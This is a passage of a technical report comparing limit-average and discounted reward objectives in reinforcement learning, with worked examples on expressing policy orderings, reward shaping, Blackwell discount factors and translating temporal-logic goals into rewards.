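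Subramani and colleagues use a version with a random starting state to show that discounted and regularised rewards both fail. The long-run frequencies show that limit averages fail too:

| Policy | A on the left | B on the left | A on the right | B on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BA | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AA | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first two rows add up to 1/2 in every column, and so do the last two. For every reward function, therefore,

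J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB).

If AB and BA both ranked above AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. More generally, if a weighted average of the frequencies in one group of policies equals a weighted average of those in another, a limit average cannot rank every policy in the first group above every policy in the second.

Giving the reward function memory solves this problem. Subramani and colleagues build a reward machine that stores the last action and gives a reward of 1 when the next one differs. If the designer averages those rewards instead of discounting them, AB and BA have a gain of 1, while AA and BB have a gain of 0.

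### Solving for the reward function

For a finite list of policies, a computer can settle the question. Abel and colleagues give a method for discounted sums that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. To adapt it to limit averages, replace the discounted visit counts with long-run frequencies:

1. Compute the frequency of each state–action pair under each policy. These are enough, because the environment fixes the probabilities of the next state.
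2. Treat the reward for each pair as an unknown. Each policy's gain is then a weighted sum of the unknowns.
3. For each policy and the next one down the list, require the higher gain to exceed the lower by at least 1, or the two to be equal if the policies tie.
4. Solve these linear constraints with a linear-programming solver.

The margin in step 3 is necessary because a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy the constraints if they only required "at least as high". Any positive margin works, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number multiplies the margins by the same number.

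For the four deterministic policies of the switch, the frequencies are as follows.

| Policy | Hold in 0 | Flip in 0 | Hold in 1 | Flip in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hold in 0, flip in 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Flip in 0, hold in 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flip in both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose that flipping wears out the switch. The designer wants as few flips as possible and, among policies that flip equally often, prefers more time in state 0. This gives the order in the table, from best to worst. Write h₀ and f₀ for the rewards for holding and flipping in state 0, and h₁ and f₁ for those in state 1. The constraints are

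0.5h₀ + 0.5h₁ ≥ 0.8h₀ + 0.2f₁ + 1

0.8h₀ + 0.2f₁ ≥ 0.2f₀ + 0.8h₁ + 1

0.2f₀ + 0.8h₁ ≥ 0.5f₀ + 0.5f₁ + 1.

One solution is h₀ = 11.25, h₁ = 8.75 and f₀ = f₁ = 0. The four gains are then 10, 9, 7 and 0, so a limit average can express this ordering of the four policies.

Suppose the designer wants the switch to divide its time evenly between the two states. "Hold in both" and "flip in both" each spend half the time in state 0, so they should tie at the top. The other two policies spend 80% and 20% of the time there, so they should tie at the bottom. Let the top pair have gain x and the bottom pair gain y. Averaging the two middle rows of the table, which belong to the bottom pair, gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Adding 0.8 of the first row to 0.2 of the last, which belong to the top pair, gives the same four numbers. So x = y, which contradicts the required margin, and the constraints have no solution.

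If the solver finds no solution, Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, guarantees that some combination of the constraints cancels all the unknown rewards and leaves a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The designer can use that combination to identify which preferences conflict.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of policies listed. That number can be very large, since an environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues also show that the discounted version becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a fixed finite set, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

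The method also works for several environments at once, by combining their constraints. Abel and colleagues prove that, for discounted sums, a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore have no suitable reward, even if each environment has one.

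Failures also occur outside contrived examples. In experiments with discounted rewards, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These figures do not carry over directly to limit averages, but the tests for discounted and limit-average rewards use linear constraints of the same form.

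### An exact condition for unichain environments

A full policy ordering also covers infinitely many randomised policies, which no finite list can include. For unichain environments, the following condition settles whether a limit average can express the full ordering. The condition is derived here by combining the known geometry of long-run frequencies with a standard theorem from economics:

**In a finite unichain environment, a policy ordering is a limit-average ordering exactly when it depends only on long-run frequencies and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on them.**

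Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. They proved that a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function exactly when the preferences satisfy certain axioms. For frequency vectors x, y and z, the axioms are:

- **Total preorder:** any two vectors are comparable, and the ranking is transitive. Every policy ordering satisfies this by definition.
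- **Continuity:** if x ranks above y and y above z, then some mixture of x and z ranks above y, and some other mixture of them ranks below y. Both mixtures must give positive weight to x and to z.
- **Independence:** x ranks above y exactly when a mixture of x and z ranks above the same mixture of y and z, for every z and every positive weight on x and y.

The axioms require that the environment allow mixtures of frequencies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that the vectors satisfying the balance equations form a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, each point of this polytope in a unichain environment is the frequency vector of some stationary policy and a mixture of the vectors of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto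 Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the frequencies also do not depend on the starting distribution.

For the switch, the polytope is a quadrilateral with the four deterministic policies at its corners. The midpoint between "hold in 0, flip in 1" and "flip in 0, hold in 1" has frequencies of 0.4 for holding and 0.1 for flipping in each state. The policy that attains it holds with probability 0.8 in each state. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a different policy, which holds with probability 0.5 in each state and has all four frequencies equal to 0.25.

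One direction of the proof is short. The gain of a mixture is the same mixture of the gains, so every limit-average ordering satisfies the axioms. For the other direction, suppose an ordering depends only on frequencies and satisfies the axioms:

1. Treat the deterministic policies as the outcomes of a lottery. The lottery's probabilities, used as weights on their frequency vectors, give a point of the polytope. Rank each lottery as the ordering ranks that point.
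2. Mixing two lotteries mixes their points in the same proportions, so the ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms too. The theorem then provides a utility for each deterministic policy, such that the lotteries rank by expected utility.
3. Two lotteries that give the same point must tie, so they have the same expected utility. Expected utility is therefore a function of the frequency vector alone, and it respects mixtures.
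4. Any such function is a weighted sum of the frequencies plus a constant. Since the frequencies add up to 1, adding the constant to every weight has the same effect. The resulting weights are the rewards, and their limit average reproduces the ordering.

In the quadrilateral, a reward function corresponds to a direction in which the gain rises. Two policies tie if they lie on the same line perpendicular to that direction. Rotating the direction through a full circle changes the ranking of the corners 12 times, because each of the six pairs of corners swaps order twice. The limit average can therefore produce 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the switch's four deterministic policies.

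An ordering can pass the linear test for every deterministic policy and still fail on randomised ones. This happens with the designer who wanted few flips first and more time in state 0 second. Both policies that flip in exactly one state flip on 20% of steps, and the one that holds in state 0 ranks higher. Mixing that policy with even a tiny share of "flip in both" raises the flip rate above 20%, so the mixture ranks below the other policy. This violates continuity. The rewards that solved the linear problem rank the four deterministic policies correctly but misrank some of the randomised ones.

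An ordering based on a threshold violates independence. Suppose all policies that spend at least 60% of their time in state 0 tie, and rank above all others. A policy that spends 80% of its time there then ranks above one that spends 20%. Mixing each of them, at a weight of 10%, with a policy that spends 80% of its time in state 0 gives shares of 80% and 74%. The two mixtures tie, although independence requires the first mixture to rank higher.

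Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for discounted sums. If a designer has several reward functions and ranks policies by some combination of their scores, a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the scores also reproduces it. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by their lowest score, by one score with another as a tie-breaker, or by one score subject to a minimum on another. The same argument works for gains in a unichain environment, because it only requires the set of frequencies to be convex.

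Skalse and Abate also warn that results from decision theory do not always carry over to reinforcement learning. The number of possible runs may be infinite, policies may be unable to produce some lotteries over them, and many utility functions over runs do not correspond to any reward function. The derivation for unichain environments avoids these problems by using the finite set of deterministic policies as outcomes. Every mixture of these policies is attainable, and requiring policies with equal frequencies to rank equally excludes utility functions that no reward function could match.

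Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate the axioms are unreasonable. Independence is harder to defend for long-run frequencies than for lotteries. Only one outcome of a lottery happens, so it is natural to judge each outcome separately. Over a long run of the switch, the agent spends time in both states, and a designer may value the balance between them. The even-split goal violates independence because it depends on this balance, and it is not irrational.

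### Why the condition fails in multichain environments

In a multichain environment, the frequencies that stationary policies can attain may not form a convex set. Suppose the agent starts in a room where actions A and B keep it in place and X moves it permanently to a second room. In the second room, actions D and E both keep it in place. If a stationary policy has any chance of choosing X, the agent eventually crosses, as in Brázdil and colleagues' example of a permanent crossing. No stationary policy therefore divides the agent's long-run time between the rooms.

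Because there are no mixtures across the two rooms for the axioms to restrict, an ordering can satisfy the axioms wherever a mixture is attainable even though no limit average can express it. One such ordering gives each policy that stays in the first room a score of x, the share of steps on which it chooses A. It gives each policy that crosses a score of y², where y is the long-run share of steps on which it chooses D. Within each room, the ordering favours a larger share, so it satisfies continuity and independence there.

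A limit average would have to give B and E the same reward, because always choosing B ties with crossing and then always choosing E. For the same reason, A and D would need the same reward. Choosing D half the time would then tie with choosing A half the time, but in the required ordering it ties with choosing A a quarter of the time.

Only policies with memory can attain the missing mixtures. In a multichain environment, the equal-frequency, mixture and linear tests remain valid once the designer fixes the starting distribution, but the axioms are no longer guaranteed to be enough.

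A small change can make an environment multichain. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives an example where letting the agent stay in one particular state is enough. A designer who adds a "wait" action should therefore check again whether the environment is unichain.

### Reward changes that keep the ordering

Different reward functions can produce the same ordering, so a designer can often choose one that is easier to learn from. Three changes leave every limit-average ordering intact:

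- **Multiplying every reward by the same positive number** multiplies every gain by that number.
- **Adding the same constant to every reward** adds that constant to every gain.
- **Adding a potential difference** leaves every gain the same.

A potential assigns a number φ(s) to each state. The designer replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + φ(s′) − φ(s). Over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward changes by the potential of the final state minus that of the first. This difference is bounded, so dividing it by n gives a quantity that goes to zero as n grows, and the limit average stays the same. This also holds in multichain environments.

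In the switch, take φ(0) = 6.25 and φ(1) = 0, and start from the rewards found earlier: 11.25 and 8.75 for holding in states 0 and 1, and 0 for flipping. Holding in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, so its expected reward falls by 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25. The changes for all four choices are:

| Choice | Old reward | Change | New expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in 0 | 11.25 | −1.25 | 10 |
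| Flip in 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Hold in 1 | 8.75 | +1.25 | 10 |
| Flip in 1 | 0 | +5 | 5 |

The new rewards look quite different, but the gains of the four deterministic policies are still 10, 9, 7 and 0.

For discounted sums, the corresponding term is γφ(s′) − φ(s). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding this term preserves the ordering of policies, and shows that shifting the potential φ by a constant can make learning more efficient. For limit averages, such a shift has no effect because the constant cancels in φ(s′) − φ(s).

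Some forms of reward shaping for average rewards do not guarantee that the whole policy ordering is preserved. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) defines potentials on state–action pairs and proves that the original optimal policy can be recovered from the values the agent learns, but the optimal policy for the shaped reward may differ from the original.

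A potential difference can also change how bias breaks ties. In Yu and Heidt's stay-or-leave example, bias favours leaving when the reward for leaving is 1 and all other rewards are 0. With a potential of −2 on the final state and 0 on the first, the reward for leaving becomes −1. Both gains are still 0, but bias now favours staying.

In a unichain environment where every state–action pair has a positive frequency under some policy, no other changes to the expected rewards preserve the ordering. If two reward functions produce the same ordering, some positive multiple of one differs from the other by a constant on the whole polytope. The balance equations then imply that, apart from this constant, the rewards differ by a potential difference. Changes such as clipping large rewards or taking the logarithms of rewards preserve the ordering only if they have this form. The designer can also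 freely change the rewards of any state–action pairs that have a frequency of 0 under every policy.

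## Choosing between a limit average and a discounted sum

Plan A pays 1 at every step. Plan B pays 0 for five steps and then 1.2 at every step forever. Their limit averages are 1 and 1.2, so a limit average ranks B higher. The discounted sums are 1/(1 − γ) for A and 1.2γ⁵/(1 − γ) for B, so a discounted sum ranks B higher only when 1.2γ⁵ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.964. The discounted sums are 10 for A and 7.09 for B at γ = 0.9, and 100 for A and 114.1 for B at γ = 0.99.

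The threshold rises with the delay. If plan B gave no reward for 50 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.9964, and for 500 steps it would have to exceed 0.9996. For any fixed γ, a long enough delay reverses the ranking. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this point to Schwartz, who showed that discounting can fail to select the best policy however large γ is. It also gives an example where a discounted agent chooses an inferior "printer loop" whenever γ is below about 0.803.

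Raising γ corrects the ranking of A and B, but it does not always correct a whole policy ordering, because there are some limit-average orderings that a discounted sum cannot reproduce with any choice of rewards and γ.

### A jump that discounting cannot reproduce

Subramani and colleagues prove this in Proposition B.26 using an environment with two rooms. The agent starts in the first room, where at each step it can stay or leave for the second room, where it remains forever. A stationary policy is determined by α, the probability of leaving at each step. With a reward of 1 for each step in the first room and 0 in the second, the scores are as follows.

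| Probability of leaving (α) | Limit average | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 | 90.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 | 50.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The limit average ranks "never leave" first, and every other policy ties below it. The proof that no discounted sum can produce this ordering, even with a reward machine, has five steps:

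1. The agent is still in the first room at step t with probability (1 − α)ᵗ. Its expected total reward over n steps is therefore (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α, which never exceeds 1/α.
2. Dividing by n gives a limit average of 0 for every positive α. If α = 0, the agent earns 1 at every step and the limit average is 1.
3. Now take any reward machine. It has finitely many rewards, so none is larger in size than some number c. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹, an agent that might leave has made the same transitions through step t as one that never leaves. The machine then pays both agents the same reward at that step. In all other cases, the two rewards differ by at most 2c.
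4. Adding up the discounted differences shows that the two scores differ by at most 2cα/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γα)). This bound goes to 0 as α does.
5. If all policies with positive α tie, they share a single score. By step 4, "never leave" must have that score too, so it ties with them instead of ranking first.

The machine's memory can record that the agent has left, but this does not help because when α is small, the agent usually leaves so late that discounting has made the rewards negligible. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one memory state, so the proof covers it as well. Temporal logic can express the ordering because the formula "never enter the second room" is true with probability 1 if α = 0 and with probability 0 otherwise.

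Whether a designer should want this jump depends on how long the system will run. Suppose leaving the first room represents a fatal accident with a probability of one in a million per step. A machine that the operator will retire after 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of avoiding the accident, but the limit average ranks it equal to a machine that has the accident immediately. A discounted sum with γ = 0.9999 gives the first machine about 9,901, compared with 10,000 for a perfectly safe one and 1 for the immediate accident, which fits the operator's situation far better. If the system runs indefinitely, the accident is certain and the equal ranking is right.

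The jump also makes training harder. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that a small change in the policy can change the gain drastically, which can make gradient-based methods inefficient. In the two-room example, an agent that explores by occasionally trying every action has a gain of 0, no matter how rarely it explores.

Discounted sums can in turn express orderings that limit averages cannot, as in the earlier example of a fork with two paths to the same destination.

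### Disagreement without a jump

In the two-state switch, no discounted sum reproduces the gain's ordering of all stationary policies, even though the gain changes smoothly with the policy, so jumps are not the only obstacle. This report derives the argument for this result rather than taking it from the literature.

With a reward of 1 in state 0, the gain is q/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of leaving states 0 and 1, so it depends only on the ratio q/p. On a graph with p and q as axes, policies with equal gains lie on a ray from the origin. A discounted sum that ordered policies the same way would have to be constant along each ray.

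Let r₀ and r₁ be the expected one-step rewards in the two states under any reward function the designer likes. Each may depend on how often the agent flips there, so r₀ has the form a₀ + b₀p and r₁ the form a₁ + b₁q. Solving the two equations for the discounted values gives, from state 0,

V(0) = [ (1 − γ + γq)·r₀ + γp·r₁ ] / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γ(p + q)) ].

Along a ray, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in the distance from the origin. If such a ratio is constant over any interval of the ray, it is constant wherever its denominator is not zero. The denominator here is positive all the way to the origin, so the value along the ray would equal the value at p = q = 0, which is a₀/(1 − γ). All the rays meet at the origin, so all policies would tie. They do not all tie under the limit average, so no choice of rewards and γ reproduces its ordering.

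The proof needs only the formula at p = q = 0, even though no policy of the switch reaches that point, because both probabilities are at least 0.2. The rays through "hold in 0, flip in 1" and "flip in 0, hold in 1" touch the set of policies only at a corner, but those two policies must also have the common value because the discounted value is continuous. The same reasoning applies to any fixed starting distribution and to reward machines that take only the states as input.

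Comparing only the four deterministic policies can miss the disagreement between the two objectives. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, their discounted sums at γ = 0.9 are 7.7, 5, 5 and 2.3, which rank them in the same order as their limit averages of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. But the stochastic policy with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4 and the one with p = 0.4 and q = 0.8 both have a limit average of 2/3, while their discounted sums are 6.41 and 6.53.

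### The claim that discounting changes nothing

These results seem to conflict with a well-known argument that the discount factor has no effect on the ranking of policies in a continuing task. Sutton and Barto present this argument in their textbook, and *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) develops it.

Let f(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s. If one draws the starting state from f, the state at every later step also has distribution f. The expected reward is then the gain J at every step, and the expected discounted sum is J + γJ + γ²J + …, so

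Σ f(s)·V(s) = J/(1 − γ), with the sum over all s.

For "hold in 0, flip in 1" with γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 8.2 and 7.2. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 8, which is the gain, 0.8, divided by 1 − γ = 0.1. For "hold in both" and "flip in both", the weighted average is 5 in each case. Dividing every gain by 1 − γ leaves the ordering unchanged, so the weighted average ranks policies exactly as the limit average does, for every γ. Naik and colleagues point out that the same holds for any other way of weighting future steps if the weights have a finite sum.

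This identity and Proposition B.26 are both correct, and they don't conflict because they use different starting distributions. Subramani and colleagues fix one starting distribution as part of the environment and use it for every policy, whereas in the identity each policy has its own. In the two rooms, the policy "never leave" starts in the first room, and every other policy starts in the second, where it would eventually end up. The jump at α = 0 therefore now occurs in the starting distribution. The argument about rays fails here because the weights on V(0) and V(1) also vary with p and q.

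Naik and colleagues weight states in this way to give each policy a single score. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. An optimal policy always exists when the agent can use any policy, but there may be none when it cannot. Suppose an agent cannot tell the switch's two states apart and must therefore flip equally often in both. From state 0 it does best by never flipping, and from state 1 by always flipping, so no available policy is best from both. Policies are normally restricted with function approximation, because the neural network or similar model used can represent only some of them. The paper's title refers to the problem this creates, which is that without a single score for each policy there is nothing to optimise.

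A fixed starting distribution would provide such a score. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to its starting states. This objection is strong for a single agent that runs for years, but weaker for a product that starts thousands of times in a known condition, since its designer has good reason to care about the start.

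They also state that the limit average always has a best representable policy. This is true in unichain environments if the set of available policies includes its limits, but it can fail when the gain is discontinuous in the policy. Suppose the agent starts in a room with no reward and must choose "go" with the same probability α in every room. Choosing "go" in the first room moves the agent permanently to a second room, where "go" gives 0 and "stay" gives 1. The gain is 1 − α for every positive α but 0 for α = 0, so a smaller positive α always improves on a larger one, and no policy is best. The discounted sum from the first room does have a best policy, with α at about 0.24 when γ = 0.9.

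The identity does not imply that an ordinary discounted algorithm will find the policy with the highest limit average, as Naik and colleagues themselves note. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and moves towards the action with the highest estimate. It compares actions only from the same state, so it does not account for how the choice affects the time the agent will spend in each state.

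Their example has one state with a choice. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives 2 after a delay. Suppose that both routes return to the choice after five steps and that the reward of 2 comes on the fifth. The gains are then 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right. With γ = 0.5, the discounted values at the choice are 1.03 for left and 0.13 for right, so a discounted agent goes left. Averaged over the five states of each loop, the discounted values are 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, as the identity requires, so right is better by that measure. The agent at the choice goes right only when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires a γ above about 0.84. The discount factor therefore changes the problem that such an algorithm solves.

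### Reasons to discount

One reason to discount is mathematical convenience. Algorithms for estimating values repeatedly replace each state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, two sets of estimates that differ by at most 10 before an update differ by at most 9 after it. The update is a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point. Without discounting, two sets of estimates that differ by 10 in every state still differ by 10 after the update. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) state in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that the average-reward update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, and that its equation has more than one solution.

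Evaluating a policy under a limit average is less difficult than it sounds, because Tian and colleagues fix the constant that the evaluation equation leaves free in a unichain environment. Their method then converges to a single answer, and its running time grows with the difficulty of the problem at the same rate as in the discounted case. The contraction that discounting provides also weakens as γ approaches 1, where a discounted sum more closely imitates an average. Halving the error takes about seven updates at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

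A better reason to discount is that early rewards sometimes matter, and the limit average ignores them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour policies that finish a task sooner. In one of its examples, two policies always succeed but take different numbers of steps on average, and a third succeeds only with probability p. The faster of the two reliable policies is optimal under the discounted sum once γ is above some threshold between p and 1, because discounting is then weak enough for accuracy to come before speed.

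Discounting can also make it optimal never to reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six positions with the goal at one end. Retreating from the goal forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), and walking to the goal has a discounted cost of 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. For positive γ up to about 0.916, retreating has the lower discounted cost, so the optimal agent never reaches a goal that is five steps away. The long-run average cost per step is 0 for reaching the goal and 1 for retreating, so the limit average favors reaching the goal. If the designer also cares about the route, bias optimality can break ties between policies that reach the goal, without any discount factor.

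Discounting can also reduce noise. If each reward has an independent random part with variance 1, the discounted sum has variance 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that in some applications γ serves only to control the variance of gradient estimates or to make an algorithm converge. These are good reasons to discount during training, but not to judge the finished policy by its discounted sum. Zurek and Chen, for example, use a discounted problem with a tuned γ to obtain their sample bound for limit averages.

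Finally, the designer may value early rewards more because money earns interest or because the task may end at any time. Then γ is part of the objective and the limit average is the wrong choice, but γ has to match the length of a step. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, considers pricing programs that act every half hour. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. A yearly factor of 0.95 would require about 0.999997 per step. Frick adds that discounted values become very large when γ is that close to 1, which causes numerical problems, and uses the limit average instead.

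### What happens as γ approaches 1

The discounted value of a stationary policy from state s splits into three parts:

V(s) = J(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + a remainder that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Here J(s) is the gain from s and h(s) is the bias, defined as a total. For "hold in both" from state 0 of the switch, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is 1.25. At γ = 0.99, the first two parts give 50 + 1.25 = 51.25, and the exact value is 51.23. The first part grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which produces the very large numbers. Some deep-learning methods remove it by subtracting the average reward from every reward before discounting, a technique called reward centering.

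Subtracting one policy's expansion from another's shows how the discounted sum orders them when γ is close to 1. If their gains differ, the difference in gain divided by 1 − γ outweighs the other terms, and the discounted sum agrees with the limit average. If their gains are equal, that term cancels and the policy with the higher bias from the starting distribution ranks higher. If their biases are also equal, smaller terms determine the order. For a finite set of policies, the discounted ordering therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. This final ordering keeps all the strict preferences of the limit average and breaks its ties, except between policies with the same discounted value at every γ close to 1.

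The expansion also gives a rough estimate of the γ above which the discounted sum ranks two policies as the limit average does. In the opening example, plan B averages 0.2 more per step, but its bias is 6 lower because it forgoes 1.2 on each of five steps. The two effects balance when 0.2/(1 − γ) = 6, or γ ≈ 0.967, close to the exact 0.964.

When there are infinitely many policies, there may be no such γ. If the agent can also choose at the start to enter a third room that pays 0.5 at every step forever, doing so has a gain of 0.5. The limit average therefore ranks this choice above every policy that leaves the first room for the second with a small probability α. The discounted sum reverses this ranking whenever α is below (1 − γ)/γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 shrinks the range of misranked policies from about α < 0.01 to about α < 0.001, but no γ below 1 eliminates it.

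This does not affect the search for the best policy, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Each one's discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the values of any two either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The policy for the last segment, which ends at γ = 1, is Blackwell-optimal and has the highest gain. A high enough γ therefore gives an optimality-preserving translation from the limit average to a discounted sum, though in general not an order-preserving one.

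### How close to 1 is close enough

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The paper proves that every finite environment has one. It also warns against a common confusion with the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, because other policies may tie with it later. In its example, the agent chooses once between three reward sequences, each followed by zeros:

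- **Action 1:** 1
- **Action 2:** 0, 6, −8
- **Action 3:** 0, 8/3, −16/9

Action 1 is optimal for γ up to 1/4 and again from 1/2 onwards, and action 2 is better in between. At γ = 3/4, action 3 ties with action 1 at a score of exactly 1, so a solver run at that value may return action 3. Because only action 1 is Blackwell-optimal, this tie makes the Blackwell discount factor 3/4 rather than 1/2. All three actions have a gain of 0, so choosing the wrong one reduces early reward but not the long-run average.

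The paper shows that with only two actions, the preferred action can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Finding the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore does not show that the policy is also optimal for the limit average.

This guarantee requires an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor. The 2023 paper derived one from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, without any assumption about recurrent classes. The proof treats the factor as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and uses a theorem on how close two roots can be. For the two-state switch with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula requires γ to be within about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1.

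Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve this greatly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M, they prove that γ is high enough if (1 − γ)/γ is less than

1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · B),

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. In the switch, n = 2, W = 1, M = 5 and B = 3, so any γ above 60/61, or about 0.984, is enough. The actual Blackwell discount factor is 0, because "hold in 0, flip in 1" is the only optimal policy at every positive γ.

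The bound still deteriorates quickly as the environment grows. With ten states and probabilities in tenths, it requires γ to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. Much of this is unavoidable, as Allamigeon and colleagues show with a family of hard environments. In a small member of this family, with the signs reversed so that the agent maximises reward, the agent can either wait, with a reward of 0, or attempt a climb, with a reward of −1. The climb has three stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Climbing has a gain of 1 and waiting a gain of 0, yet a discounted agent starts to climb only when γ exceeds about 0.999. With nine stages, γ would have to be within about a billionth of 1. The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ in the bound therefore cannot be improved, though whether the factor B is needed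 remains open.

Deterministic environments are easier if the designer only wants the highest gain. Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that 1/(1 − γ) then needs to grow no faster than the cube of the number of states. The version by Allamigeon and colleagues requires (1 − γ)/γ < 1/(4W · C(n + 1, 3)) for n ≥ 5 states. The choice between plans A and B can be modeled with six states and, after multiplying by five, rewards of 0, 5 and 6. The formula then requires γ to be above 840/841, or about 0.9988, although 0.964 would be enough. Blackwell optimality can be much more demanding, since in some deterministic environments the required 1/(1 − γ) grows faster than any power of the number of states.

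For environments that are both random and multichain, Allamigeon and colleagues give the first bound for gain optimality alone that depends only on the problem's structure and size. Earlier bounds assumed a unichain environment or required the designer to already know the limit-average optimum.

These guarantees are most useful when the designer knows the transition probabilities. Linear programming can then find the discounted optimum in polynomial time even when γ is extremely close to 1, although methods whose running time grows with 1/(1 − γ) become impractical. Naik and colleagues object that a learning agent, which does not know the probabilities, cannot work out the critical γ, and that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. Estimating the probabilities from data does not remove the problem. If the designer observes each action 1,000 times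 in each of ten states, the estimates have a common denominator of 1,000. With W = 1, the bound then requires a γ within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1, and more observations would require a γ even closer to 1.

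## Turning a temporal-logic goal into a limit average

A temporal-logic formula can state a goal precisely, but most learning algorithms need a reward at every step, so a designer who wants to use both must translate the formula into rewards. For limit averages, a translation exists for every LTL formula and every ω-regular goal if the rewards can depend on memory. The known general translation identifies the best policies correctly but can misrank the others.

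### Without memory, neither covers the other

Subramani and colleagues prove in Proposition B.30 that LTL cannot express some simple limit-average orderings. Their environment has one state and three actions, A, B and C, which all lead back to it. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C" limit averages of 1, 0 and −1. Each policy produces one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. A formula can therefore give the three policies at most two different scores, so at least two of them tie.

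The same restriction applies to deterministic policies in any deterministic environment. Suppose three coffee robots deliver every 10, 20 and 40 steps. "Always eventually a delivery" is true of all three. "Always a delivery within the next 20 steps" separates the slowest robot from the other two, but no single formula ranks all three. In a random environment, the probability that a formula is true can take more than two values. If three actions lead to permanent success with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and otherwise to permanent failure, the probability of "eventually success" ranks them correctly.

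In the other direction, the earlier fork example showed that a limit average cannot express "eventually A" when both paths end in the same place. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a second example, in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road. Every transition is certain. Suppose that some reward function made only the right policies optimal:

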